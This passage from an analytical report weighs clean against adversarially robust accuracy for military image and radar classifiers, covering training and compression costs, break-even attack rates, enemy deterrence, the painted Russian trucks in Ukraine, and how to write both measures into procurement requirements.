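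The extrapolation is only a rough guide because it spans nine orders of magnitude and comes from one dataset and one family of networks. But the forecast of slow progress has held so far, since the same model still led RobustBench in April 2026.

The limit near 90% may come partly from the test. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered images that fooled the record model. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the model got right, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the alteration had left no clear object or had produced a convincing picture of another class. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

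Three researchers are a very small sample, but the result weakens the argument by Raghunathan and colleagues that human vision is unaffected by changes of 8/255. On pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, such a change can sometimes make a horse look like something else. A distant vehicle may cover no more pixels than that, so some of the missing robust accuracy may be impossible to achieve however much computing is used.

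### The cost of running a robust model

Adversarial training doesn't increase the computation needed to run a given network, which still classifies an image in one forward pass however many attack steps its developer used in training. But developers tend to choose bigger networks for adversarial training, and these take more computation to run. Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that adversarial training often requires wider or deeper networks to achieve a good balance between clean and robust accuracy.

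In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28 raised the clean accuracy of ordinary models by 1 point. With free adversarial training, the same move raised clean accuracy by 3 points and robust accuracy by 2. A buyer whose drone can run only the smaller network therefore gives up more clean accuracy by choosing a robust model than a comparison of large networks would suggest.

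A developer can move some of this computation from the deployed system to the ground by training a smaller network on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the best network size for a given computing budget adds only about 10% to the training computation, with no loss of performance. One of their networks, with 79 million weights, had a robust accuracy of 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than the previous record holder, which had 267 million. For a weapon or satellite with limited power, halving the network is well worth 10% more training.

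### Compressing robust radar models

*ARMOR* (March 2026) describes a way to shrink robust SAR models after training. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained three networks with ten-step PGD at 8/255, then removed whole channels (groups of weights that each detect one pattern), starting with those whose removal would save the most computation with the least apparent harm. After each removal, they attacked the network with 20-step PGD, and they stopped when robust accuracy had dropped by more than 5% of its original value. Ten more passes of adversarial training repaired some of the damage. Finally, they stored the weights as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

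The results cover MSTAR and a dataset of ships:

| Network and dataset | Size, before → after | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, MSTAR | 1.96 → 0.54 MB | 97.57% → 97.48% | 75.71% → 73.77% |
| AlexNet, MSTAR | 228.12 → 12.50 MB | 92.29% → 92.41% | 75.42% → 73.11% |
| Two-Stream, MSTAR | 1.01 → 0.18 MB | 94.76% → 94.06% | 83.79% → 82.47% |
| Attn-CNN, ships | 1.96 → 0.66 MB | 54.52% → 52.75% | 42.36% → 40.74% |
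| AlexNet, ships | 228.12 → 17.88 MB | 44.96% → 44.56% | 39.04% → 38.99% |
| Two-Stream, ships | 1.01 → 0.24 MB | 52.05% → 51.40% | 41.81% → 41.29% |

Compression lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.8 points and robust accuracy by at most 2.3 points. The headline 18.3-fold reduction is for AlexNet, an old and very large network, on MSTAR. Switching to the Two-Stream network reduces size more than compressing AlexNet does, because even the compressed AlexNet is 12 times the size of the uncompressed Two-Stream network, which also has higher clean and robust accuracy.

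Wickramasinghe and colleagues then ran the compressed models on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They compared it with a server processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU). These are the times and energy per MSTAR image:

| Network | Uncompressed, CPU | Uncompressed, GPU | Compressed, GPU | Compressed, FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
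| Attn-CNN | 10.18 ms, 791 mJ | 2.82 ms, 197 mJ | 0.49 ms, 28 mJ | 0.44 ms, 12 mJ |
| AlexNet | 10.90 ms, 682 mJ | 1.08 ms, 170 mJ | 0.40 ms, 32 mJ | 0.22 ms, 6 mJ |
| Two-Stream | 3.12 ms, 240 mJ | 0.95 ms, 68 mJ | 0.37 ms, 16 mJ | 0.29 ms, 7 mJ |

The paper's largest claims, 68.1 times faster and 169.7 times more energy-efficient, come from comparing compressed AlexNet on the FPGA with uncompressed AlexNet on the CPU, using the ship images. When both run the same compressed model, the FPGA is between 0.97 and 2.4 times as fast as the GPU and uses between a half and a fifth of the energy. At 50 images per second, Attn-CNN would draw about 0.6 watts on the FPGA, 1.4 on the GPU and 40 on the CPU, which could be too much for a small satellite.

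A test on a smaller FPGA is more relevant to such a satellite because that FPGA has resources similar to those of a chip made for use in space. Compressing Attn-CNN for speed cut its time per image from 17.38 to 3.33 ms but lowered its robust accuracy from 75.71% to 70.76%, a bigger loss than on the large chip.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured all these savings against models that were already robust, so the results do not show how much robustness adds to the computing required. A developer could compress a standard model too, perhaps further, since it would have no robust accuracy to protect.

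### What a programme has to budget for

A military model needs retraining whenever a new vehicle appears, the landscape changes or an update alters the sensor's images. Each update repeats the multiplied cost of adversarial training. Suppose that ordinary training takes 2 hours on one graphics processor and ten-step PGD takes 22, and that a programme updates the models for four sensors every month. These figures are invented:

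| Yearly plan | Runs | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run per update | 48 | 96 |
| One robust run per update | 48 | 1,056 |
| Five balance settings per update, three runs each | 720 | 15,840 |

The last plan lets the buyer choose between different balances of clean and robust accuracy and see how much the results vary by chance. It needs 165 times as much computing as the first. Twenty processors could do it in 33 days, so for small images the work is manageable if the programme has planned for it. Larger images need more computing, roughly in proportion to their number of pixels if the network is convolutional. If the images are security-classified, the developer may be unable to rent extra computers at short notice.

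Testing needs its own share of the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack for most of their measurements because AutoAttack takes far more computation, even though PGD tends to give robust accuracies about 1 point higher than AutoAttack does. A programme could also use PGD to compare candidates and save AutoAttack for the model it intends to field. At each update, it should also train a standard model on the same images to track the clean-accuracy gap. This adds only about a tenth to the computation needed for one robust run.

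Updates can also require hardware work. In Wickramasinghe and colleagues' method, the layout of the FPGA depends on which channels remain after compression. If an update removes different channels, engineers have to generate and load a new circuit design as well as new weights. Keeping the same channels and retraining only their weights should avoid this, but leaves the compressed network less capacity to learn a new target. A programme that expects many new targets may therefore be better off buying a chip with spare capacity than compressing the first model as much as possible.

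## How to weight performance under attack against normal performance

A buyer who knows the clean and robust accuracy of two models still has to decide how much each figure should count. That depends on how often the enemy attacks and on how much harm each mistake does, since some mistakes are far more harmful than others. The frequency of attacks may also differ between the two models, because an enemy may decide whether to attack according to which model it faces.

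### The break-even attack rate

Call the clean accuracy $C$, the robust accuracy $R$, and the attack rate (the share of inputs that the enemy alters) $q$. The model's expected accuracy is then

$$A(q) = (1-q)\,C + q\,R$$

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues use the same formula in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021). They point out that most papers on attacks and defences consider only its two extreme cases, where the enemy alters either none of the inputs or all of them.

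Suppose a robust model has $L$ points less clean accuracy than a standard model and $G$ points more robust accuracy. Choosing it loses $(1-q)L$ on unaltered inputs and gains $qG$ on altered ones. The loss and the gain are equal at the break-even attack rate:

$$q^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The invented standard model has 96% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy, while the robust model has 90% and 55%. The robust model therefore loses 6 points of clean accuracy ($L$) and gains 45 points of robust accuracy ($G$). The break-even rate is 6/51, or about 12%, where each model gets about 86% of images right. If the enemy alters 5% of images, the standard model gets 91.7% right and the robust model 88.3%. If it alters 30%, the robust model gets 79.5% right and the standard model 70.2%. For a well-known pair of CIFAR-10 models, Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even rate at about 17%.

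The measurements in earlier sections give a much wider range:

| Robust model, compared with its standard version | Attack | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 (Hou and Liu, CIFAR-10) | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 11.0 | 31.3 | 26% |
| AConvNet trained on PGD (Peng and colleagues, MSTAR) | PGD, 4/255 | 1.6 | 44.6 | 3.5% |
| The same AConvNet | Three scatterers | 1.6 | 2.8 | 36% |
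| The same AConvNet | One scatterer | 1.6 | −0.3 | None |

The radar figures are rough because Peng and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on a set of easier images. But the same network breaks even at an attack rate of 3.5% if the enemy uses PGD, and at about ten times that rate if the enemy uses three reflectors. It never breaks even against a single reflector. A break-even rate therefore has to be stated for a specific attack, just as robust accuracy does.

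$G$ can also be negative when there are too few training images. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports that adversarial training gave lower robust accuracy than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10 attacked with 2-by-2-pixel masks, although it helped on larger sets. A buyer with thirty pictures of a new launcher should check that adversarial training improves robust accuracy before working out a break-even rate.

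With more than two candidates, the buyer can calculate $A(q)$ for each and pick the one with the highest value. Hou and Liu's five networks differ only in their training budget. Against AutoAttack at 8/255, the standard network is best if the enemy alters less than 18% of images, the network trained at 2/255 is best from 18% to 23%, and the one trained at 4/255 is best from 23% to 50%. The usual training budget of 8/255 is best only if the enemy alters about half of all images or more.

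Few enemies could do that, since they can normally alter only what they control. Samsinger and colleagues conclude that the maximum share of inputs an enemy can alter may be the most influential factor in practice. If 5 of every 100 vehicles on a road belong to the enemy, the attack rate cannot exceed 5%, and the standard model has the higher overall accuracy in the invented example. But the drone is looking for those five vehicles, so a mistake about one of them matters more than a mistake about one of the other 95.

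### Giving errors different costs

If a mistake on an altered input costs $w$ times as much as one on an unaltered input, the gain counts $w$ times:

$$q^* = \frac{L}{L+wG}$$

With $w = 3$, the invented models break even at an attack rate of 6/141, or about 4%, instead of 12%. The buyer can also start from the attack rate and solve for $w$. If the enemy alters 1% of images, the robust model is the better choice only if mistakes under attack are more than 13 times as bad as ordinary ones.

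*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) derives a simpler condition. If all errors are equally serious, the break-even attack rate is the clean accuracy lost divided by the standard model's clean accuracy, here 6/96 or about 6%. This is half the figure above because the formula assumes that attacks always fool the standard model and never reduce the robust model's accuracy. At an attack rate of 10%, the robust model is the better choice under this formula, although the standard model would make fewer mistakes.

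The paper accounts for the extra expense of building a robust model, which the basic formula omits. The hypothetical robust model makes 42 fewer mistakes per 1,000 images when the enemy alters a fifth of them. Over 100,000 images that is 4,200 fewer mistakes, so spending an extra $420,000 on training and testing is worthwhile if the average mistake costs more than $100.

A single weight for all mistakes under attack is still crude. The National Academies committee's contrast between surveillance and weapon targeting ("fix and target") suggests setting a cost for each kind of mistake and each mission. Suppose that the robust model's six extra mistakes per 100 unaltered images consist of one missed target, three targets identified as the wrong type, and two civilian vehicles taken for targets. Suppose also that the enemy alters vehicles only to hide them, so that the 45 mistakes the robust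 model avoids per 100 altered images are all missed targets. The costs below are invented too:

| | Surveillance | Fix and target |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed target | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a wrong target | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of a civilian object taken for a target | 1 | 100 |
| Added cost per 100 unaltered images | 15 | 240 |
| Saving per 100 altered images | 450 | 450 |
| Break-even attack rate | 3% | 35% |

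At an attack rate of 10%, the surveillance buyer should choose the robust model and the weapon buyer should choose the standard one. The difference comes almost entirely from the two extra civilian vehicles. A false alarm about a bus takes up a few seconds of an analyst's time, but it could lead a weapon to hit the bus.

The weighting also depends on the purpose of the attack. If the enemy makes civilian vehicles look like targets, to waste missiles or provoke an atrocity, each mistake that the robust model avoids counts for 100 instead of 10. The weapon's break-even rate then falls from 35% to 5%. If a commander refuses to trade civilian deaths against missed targets at all, a maximum rate for such errors has to replace the weight.

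Some of this adjustment is possible without retraining. Software normally reports the most probable class, but it can instead report the answer with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a model gives a 20% probability that a vehicle is a launcher and 80% that it is a bus. With the costs above, ignoring the vehicle has an expected cost of 2. In surveillance, flagging it has an expected cost of 0.8, so the software should flag it. For a weapon, treating it as a target has an expected cost of 80, so the weapon should hold fire.

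*Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) treats attack and defence as a game scored by the average cost of errors. In its example, the defender did best by choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, using calibrated probabilities (ones that match how often the model is right). According to the paper, this result may change with the costs, the task and the strength of the attack. Calibration is also hard to maintain under attack. Peng and colleagues' radar network, for example, gave wrong answers with high confidence.

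### When lost accuracy stops a system working

Expected accuracy counts a fall from 96% to 90% the same as one from 70% to 64%. In some systems the first matters much more, because the system becomes unusable below a certain accuracy. Two studies of robots give the best evidence of this.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks on a mobile robot that a person starts and stops with gestures. One network reads the gestures from a camera, and another uses a laser scan to steer the robot so that it follows the person at a distance of about a metre. Networks with ordinary training performed best in the real world, although an adversarial pattern could make the robot crash. Networks with a proven guarantee against such patterns performed significantly worse, and how much worse depended mostly on how strict the guarantee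 was.

The paper also separates errors by which inputs they affect. A transient error affects a single input while the model handles all similar inputs correctly, a conditional error affects a whole kind of situation, and a systematic error affects every input. Two models with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors. A drone may recover from a transient error in the next video frame, but a conditional error could make it miss every vehicle parked under trees.

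In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods had removed the trade-off. The study, partly funded by the US Air Force, covered 456 models and three tasks. In a driving simulator, most standard models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No model trained with one of the larger perturbation budgets could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data. The simulated drives apparently included no attacks, so they measured how adversarial training affects normal driving but not how much it helps under attack.

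The gesture task has both figures:

| Network | Training budget (brightness levels) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small | 0 | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large with weight perturbation | 8 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy here because the two are measured on different sets of images. The clean set was newly collected to resemble real use. In weight perturbation, the developer also trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights.

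Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude", but their gesture figures do not support this in general. By the break-even formula, the robust ResNet50 is better than the standard one if the enemy attacks more than 25% of the time, and the robust ViT-Large is better than the standard ViT-Small if it attacks more than about 6% of the time. The conclusion makes sense for robots that nobody is attacking, which includes most robots but not a drone searching for air defences.

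The formula can recommend a model that is too inaccurate for the job. At a high attack rate it would choose the robust ResNet50, which is right on only 69% of clean images, yet the earlier experiments suggested that the robot needs an accuracy above 90% to perform acceptably. In the third task, the robot steered by laser scan with a guarantee that it would never drive into an obstacle. It needed about 80% accuracy, and none of the guaranteed networks reached that level. A buyer should therefore rule out models that are too inaccurate before comparing the rest.

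### An enemy who decides whether to attack

So far the attack rate has been fixed, but an enemy can decide whether to attack based on the model it faces. Suppose an attack takes enough effort that the enemy attacks only if doing so raises the chance of an error by more than 50 percentage points. It would attack the standard model, because that lowers accuracy from 96% to 10%, a drop of 86 points. It would not attack the robust model, because accuracy would fall by only 35 points, from 90% to 55%.

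The outcome depends on the cost of an attack, given here as a share of the value of a certain error. The accuracies are for images that the enemy could alter if it chose to:

| Cost of an attack | Enemy attacks | Standard model's accuracy | Robust model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | Both models | 10% | 55% |
| 35% to 86% | Only the standard model | 10% | 90% |
| Above 86% | Neither model | 96% | 90% |

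In the middle row, the robust model is 80 points more accurate, yet it is never attacked. An auditor would find no attacks, and 60 more mistakes per 1,000 clean images than the standard model makes. But replacing the robust model with the standard one would bring the attacks back, so a low attack rate on a robust model is poor evidence that robustness is unnecessary.

This matters even if the enemy controls only a small share of the images. If that share is $r$, the standard model's accuracy is $96 - 86r$ percent and the robust model's is 90%. The two are equal when $r$ is 6/86, or about 7%, compared with 12% for an enemy that attacks regardless.

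Deterrence works only if the enemy knows which model it faces. In the game that Samsinger and colleagues analyse, both sides choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. If the force always used the robust model, the enemy would stop attacking, but the force would then do better with the standard model, and attacks would start again. In the stable outcome, both sides mix their choices. In the invented example, if the enemy can alter any image, the force puts the robust model on a random 71% of its drones and the enemy alters 12% of the images. The 12% is the break-even rate again, because at any other rate the force would prefer one of the models.

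Expected accuracy in this outcome is about 86%. If the enemy knew for certain that every drone carried the robust model, it would not attack, and accuracy would be 90%. The force can therefore gain by letting the enemy find out, for example by publishing credible test results, as long as the results don't help the enemy build a substitute model to practise on.

The calculation depends on how the enemy counts its gains. Samsinger and colleagues count every error on an altered input as a gain for the enemy, including errors the model would have made anyway. An attack on the robust model is then worth 45 instead of 35, so an enemy whose attacks cost 40 would go ahead.

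They also separate the enemy's one-time costs, such as gathering intelligence about the model, from its costs per attack. A camouflage pattern may be expensive to design but cheap to paint on a thousand lorries. Once the pattern is designed, each attack may cost so little that the enemy attacks both models, and robustness is then worth having only if it improves results in use.

### Which decision rule fits

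The expected-value rule, which maximises $A(q)$ or minimises the average cost of errors, suits a system that makes many decisions against an enemy whose behaviour doesn't depend on the model. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, applies this reasoning to an imaginary self-driving car. One version crashes once in a million miles, and another, which is harder to attack, crashes ten times. The second is worth having only if it would prevent more than nine deliberately caused crashes over the same distance.

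A worst-case rule chooses the model with the highest robust accuracy, regardless of how often attacks happen. It suits cases where one error would be catastrophic and the enemy can attack at will, such as a sensor that must recognise a single incoming missile. Elsewhere it can give absurd results. It would choose a model with 60% clean and 56% robust accuracy over the invented robust model, giving up 30 points of clean accuracy to gain 1 point of robust accuracy. The rule also accounts only for attacks within the stated perturbation budget.

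Some rules fall between these two. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) discusses training with conditional value-at-risk, which averages the loss over the worst few per cent of alterations instead of taking the single worst. It reports that such methods have struggled to match ordinary adversarial training against standard attacks. Another measure, probabilistic robustness, is based on how likely a small random alteration to the image is to cause an error. It suits sensor noise or dirt on a lens better than attacks, because an enemy does not choose alterations at random.

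Game theory suits an enemy who observes the defence, loses something by attacking and can choose not to attack. It requires estimates of the enemy's losses and gains, which a buyer will rarely know precisely, although knowing which row of the table above applies may be enough. Hoffman notes a further difficulty for malware defences, which is that attackers can probe constantly and learn from each other. He considers autonomous weapons an easier case because engagements are episodic and capabilities change more slowly. Events in Ukraine since he wrote make the claim about slower change look doubtful.

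### The case that attacks are unlikely

The main sceptical study is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, from RAND, an American research organisation that advises the Pentagon. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They concentrate on attacks that change the physical object because, they argue, an enemy that could alter images inside a military network could do more destructive things there.

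Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote desert site with printed adversarial patches on it or along its route, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They assumed that the enemy had complete knowledge of the detection software. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero in all three models. The printed patches disrupted detection only below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work at the distances from which real surveillance aircraft operate.

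They also argue that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let the software identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough to track it. That figure is the length of 100 frames at 30 frames per second. It is too optimistic because it treats each frame as an independent chance to identify the vehicle. Successive frames show nearly the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

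In RAND's tests on radar images, adding a simulated corner reflector (a cheap metal object that returns a bright echo) to the vehicle lowered mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining brought it back to 56%. That recovery may depend on the reflector always sitting in the middle of the vehicle, because Peng and colleagues' retrained network regained much less of its lost performance against scatterers placed to fool it.

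RAND's preferred defence is to combine sensors. Suppose paint makes the camera software miss 90% of altered vehicles, while the radar, which paint does not affect, misses 4%. If the system reports a vehicle whenever either sensor finds it, and the misses are independent, it misses only 3.6%, with no adversarial training. However, false alarms add up. Two sensors that each mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for targets would together flag nearly 4%. This trade-off may suit surveillance but not a weapon. In a December 2025 article for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Shaza Arif warns, without citing a case from the field, that tampered data can also impair systems that combine several sources, and calls for sensors that are independent of one another.

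The doubts of the National Academies committee about attacks that need full access to a model, in Finding 5-1, also support the sceptics.

### The replies

RAND's own laboratory test weakens the argument that limited access protects a model. The team attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with 73% clean accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the network reduced its accuracy to 8%. One who knew neither its design nor its training data, and practised on a substitute network, still reduced it to 18%. Secrecy preserved 10 points of accuracy, and both results would be disastrous in use. The network was simple, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary. On radar images, with a much smaller perturbation budget, Peng and colleagues' PGD alterations hardly ever transferred between models.

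Physical deception needs no access to the computer. The National Academies committee wants the Air Force's red teams to study it separately from attacks in which the enemy has broken into the network. RAND's study covers only hiding objects and leaves decoys, which would flood analysts with false alarms, to future work.

Researchers have also worked on the weakness RAND found in printed patches. *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage clothing designed to keep working as a drone changes its distance and angle, and reports that it greatly reduces detection by several detectors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to a fixed set of colours so they look more like ordinary camouflage, and tests whether they carry over between four generations of a common detector.

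The evidence still comes from conditions very different from a battlefield. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its vehicle camouflage in a simulator at eight elevation angles and every two degrees around the car, but its real-world tests used 1:24 scale model cars. A model two metres from the lens looks as large as a real car at 48 metres, but without the haze, dust and vibration that come with distance.

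### Striped trucks in Ukraine

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes photographs from late May that show heavy trucks covered in white stripes or leaf-like swirls, including the wheels and tyres. The paint suggests that Russia took AI-enabled drones seriously, although a year earlier, in June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, had titled its survey of Russian and Ukrainian drones *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The trucks were a valuable target, and one monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May alone, according to *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news article from Vesti.bg.

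Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint may work better than many people realise, because the trucks no longer look like the training images. He did not expect any one pattern to work for long. The Ukrainians would need to retrain on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting.

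Nobody has published how well the paint works. Newdick points out that infrared cameras may not be affected, that a human operator still makes the critical decisions for many drones, and that a drone could be trained to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. People can spot a striped truck far more easily than a green one. In the game above, this is the main disadvantage of the attack. It matters more where people watch the video than where software searches alone, so giving software more of the search makes such attacks more attractive.

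The trucks are good evidence that an enemy will alter what a sensor sees, cheaply and on many vehicles, but weak evidence for adversarial training as researchers usually practise it. The stripes go far beyond the usual perturbation budget, and there is no sign that anyone calculated them against a particular model. A PGD-trained network might recognise a striped truck no better than a standard network would, just as Peng and colleagues' PGD-trained network did no better against a single scatterer. To apply the break-even formula, a buyer would need to measure $G$ on pictures of painted trucks.

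The better choice of model also depends on how quickly a force can retrain. Suppose Russia paints 40% of its trucks and changes the pattern every four weeks, and Ukraine needs one week to collect images and update its model. The model then faces an unfamiliar pattern on 10% of trucks, averaged over the month. If the update takes two weeks, the figure is 20%. The break-even point for the invented models lies between those two rates, so a force that updates in one week could keep the standard model, while one that takes two weeks would need the robust model. Adversarial training also needs extra computing at each update, which could slow down a fast force.

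## How to write both measures into a requirement

Once a buyer has decided how much clean accuracy to give up for robust accuracy, it has to state that decision in a requirement that suppliers can design to and testers can check. The form of the requirement can affect which of the candidate models the buyer selects.

### Capability requirements and model specifications

According to the Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025, using AI is a design choice and should not be an explicit capability requirement. A force should therefore specify the share of missile launchers that the system must identify correctly, both in ordinary conditions and when the enemy tries to deceive the sensor, rather than ask for an adversarially trained classifier. A supplier might meet this requirement by combining a camera with a radar, without adversarial training. If the supplier chooses a neural network,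 the programme office has to work out the network's required clean and robust accuracy from the capability requirement.

The department warns that programmes commonly get this step wrong, and gives the example of an imaginary detector for chemical agents. If the contract rewards only a high chance of detecting an attack, the developers will penalise missed attacks heavily in training, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that it is unusable. A contract that rewarded only robust accuracy could lower clean accuracy in the same way.

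The requirement also needs to define "robustness". The department notes that some technical communities use the word to mean insensitivity to small changes in the input, while others use it to mean that worst-case performance is still acceptable. For a mission, the department considers a system robust if it avoids unacceptable performance. A model that mistakes a launcher for a lorry both before and after an attack is insensitive to the attack but still useless. A buyer should therefore set a minimum accuracy under attack rather than a maximum drop in accuracy.

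Robust accuracy is measured under the worst alteration of each image, but it is still an average over all the images. A robust accuracy of 55% could mean 70% on the two-thirds of images taken by day and 25% on the one-third taken at night. A buyer who needs the system at night has to set a separate minimum for night images.

### Five forms and three candidates

Suppose three models compete for a contract. Two are the invented models from earlier sections, and the third, called "hardened" here, was trained against a stronger attack.

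| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 10% |
| Robust | 90% | 55% |
| Hardened | 78% | 68% |

The sample clauses below leave out the details of the test.

| Form | Sample clause | Model selected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy alone | "Clean accuracy shall be at least 95%." | Standard |
| One weighted score | "The buyer will choose the highest average of clean and robust accuracy." | Hardened |
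| Minimums on both | "Clean accuracy shall be at least 88% and robust accuracy at least 50%." | Robust |
| Minimum on one, the other maximised | "Clean accuracy shall be at least 88%. Among models that meet this, the buyer will choose the highest robust accuracy." | Robust |
| Values for each threat level | "At low threat, clean accuracy shall be at least 95%. At high threat, it shall be at least 85%, with robust accuracy of at least 50%." | Standard at low threat, robust at high threat |

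A requirement for clean accuracy alone is the easiest to test, but it is reasonable only if the enemy cannot alter what the sensor sees.

### How a weighted score can hide a poor clean accuracy

The hardened model has the higher average score, 73.0 to 72.5, although it gets 22 of every 100 unaltered images wrong and the robust model gets only 10 wrong. Under equal weighting, a supplier can give up a point of clean accuracy for every point of robust accuracy it gains without lowering its average score, no matter how low clean accuracy already is.

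The result also depends heavily on the weight:

| Weight on robust accuracy | Standard | Robust | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.4 | 86.5 | 77.0 |
| 20% | 78.8 | 83.0 | 76.0 |
| 50% | 53.0 | 72.5 | 73.0 |

If the weight on robust accuracy equals the share of images that the enemy alters, the score is the expected accuracy used to find the break-even rate. Weighting the two measures equally therefore means assuming that the enemy alters half of all images, and few buyers would say they expect that if asked.

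A different averaging formula does not solve the problem. The harmonic mean gives more weight to low values than an ordinary average does, but it puts the hardened model even further ahead, at 72.7 to 68.3. The Department of Defense objects to developers using the same formula to combine precision and recall. It argues that commanders do not value all models with the same combined score equally, because some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable. A minimum clean accuracy of 85% would rule out the hardened model before scoring.

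### How two minimums can exclude every model

Suppose the buyer raises the minimums to 92% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy. Each minimum is attainable by itself, but no candidate meets both, and the robust model, arguably the best compromise, meets neither. Among real models, a requirement of 95% clean and 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would have excluded every model on RobustBench in April 2026.

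Before setting minimums for clean and robust accuracy, a buyer can find out which pairs are attainable. The Department of Defense suggests that developers map the possible balances between detections and false alarms by training several models, not meant for use, with different error penalties. It adds that the balance that seems best may not suit the mission. Developers could map clean and robust accuracy in the same way by varying the training budget or the TRADES weight.

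The buyer can also leave room for negotiation. With thresholds of 88% for clean accuracy and 50% for robust accuracy, it might set objectives of 95% and 65%. The department expects better measurement of AI systems to let programmes trade a shortfall against one threshold for a result above the objective elsewhere, if the mission still succeeds. A model with 87% clean and 66% robust accuracy would be a sensible candidate for such a trade. The hardened model also exceeds the robust objective, but it misses the clean threshold by 10 points. Without a limit on the shortfall, such as a maximum of 2 points below either threshold, the two thresholds turn back into a weighted score with unstated weights.

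### Maximising one measure

If a requirement sets a minimum for either clean or robust accuracy and asks the developer to maximise the other, the buyer does not have to guess how high the other can go. The Department of Defense describes a similar approach to training, in which developers maximise average performance while keeping errors within acceptable limits. It says developers generally cannot identify those limits by themselves, because the limits depend on the mission.

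Which measure gets the minimum also affects what suppliers build. If clean accuracy needs only to reach 88%, a supplier gains nothing from 92% and will probably trade the extra points for robust accuracy. If robust accuracy has the minimum, the supplier will trade any excess for clean accuracy. The minimum should go on the measure that would make the system unusable if it were too low. For most surveillance systems that is clean accuracy, because analysts will stop using software that is often wrong on ordinary days.

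MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded research centre, recommends that the Pentagon's evaluators use a variant that maximises the perturbation budget. Testers plot accuracy against the size of the alteration, which gives a robustness curve, and the buyer favours the model that tolerates the largest alteration before its accuracy falls below a set threshold. The curve shows much more than a single figure at 8/255, but the ranking depends on the threshold. Among the five ResNet-18 networks that Hou and Liu trained, the one trained at 8/255 ranks first if the threshold is 30%. If the threshold is 70%, that network already falls below it at 2/255, where three of the others still pass.

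The laboratory prefers a model whose accuracy declines gradually, even if it makes slightly more errors on the original images. That is sensible when the added errors are few, but the preference sets no limit on them.

### What makes a clause testable

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists untestable and poorly defined requirements among the difficulties of testing autonomous systems. For example, "robust accuracy of at least 50%" is untestable until the buyer specifies the attack, its budget, the images, the errors that count and the standard model used for comparison.

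The clause should specify the attack's name, version and settings, and what the attacker knows. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for research proposals, distinguishes attackers who know everything about the model, those who can only send it inputs and observe its outputs, and those who have no access and know little about it. PGD training did little to protect Peng and colleagues' radar network against reflectors, so a buyer worried about reflectors or paint needs a separate clause for them.

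A fixed attack makes the test repeatable and fair to suppliers, but they can tune their models to it. The Department of Defense recommends a more flexible search for worst-case failures, in which testers use each result to choose the next test. This search is closer to how an enemy behaves, but suppliers cannot know beforehand which attacks their models must withstand. The buyer could use the fixed attack to decide whether the supplier has met the contract and the flexible search to decide whether to field the model. DARPA offers another compromise by testing defences against published attacks, including any that appear during the four-year programme.

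The budget needs units and a specified point in the processing chain where it applies. Software often compresses the wide range of values in a radar image before classifying it, so 8/255 before compression is a different change from 8/255 afterwards. MIT Lincoln Laboratory distinguishes altering the recorded data from altering the real scene. Altering the data is usually cheaper, but it may be hard to tell what real object would produce a given change in pixels, so the laboratory recommends also testing real alterations where possible.

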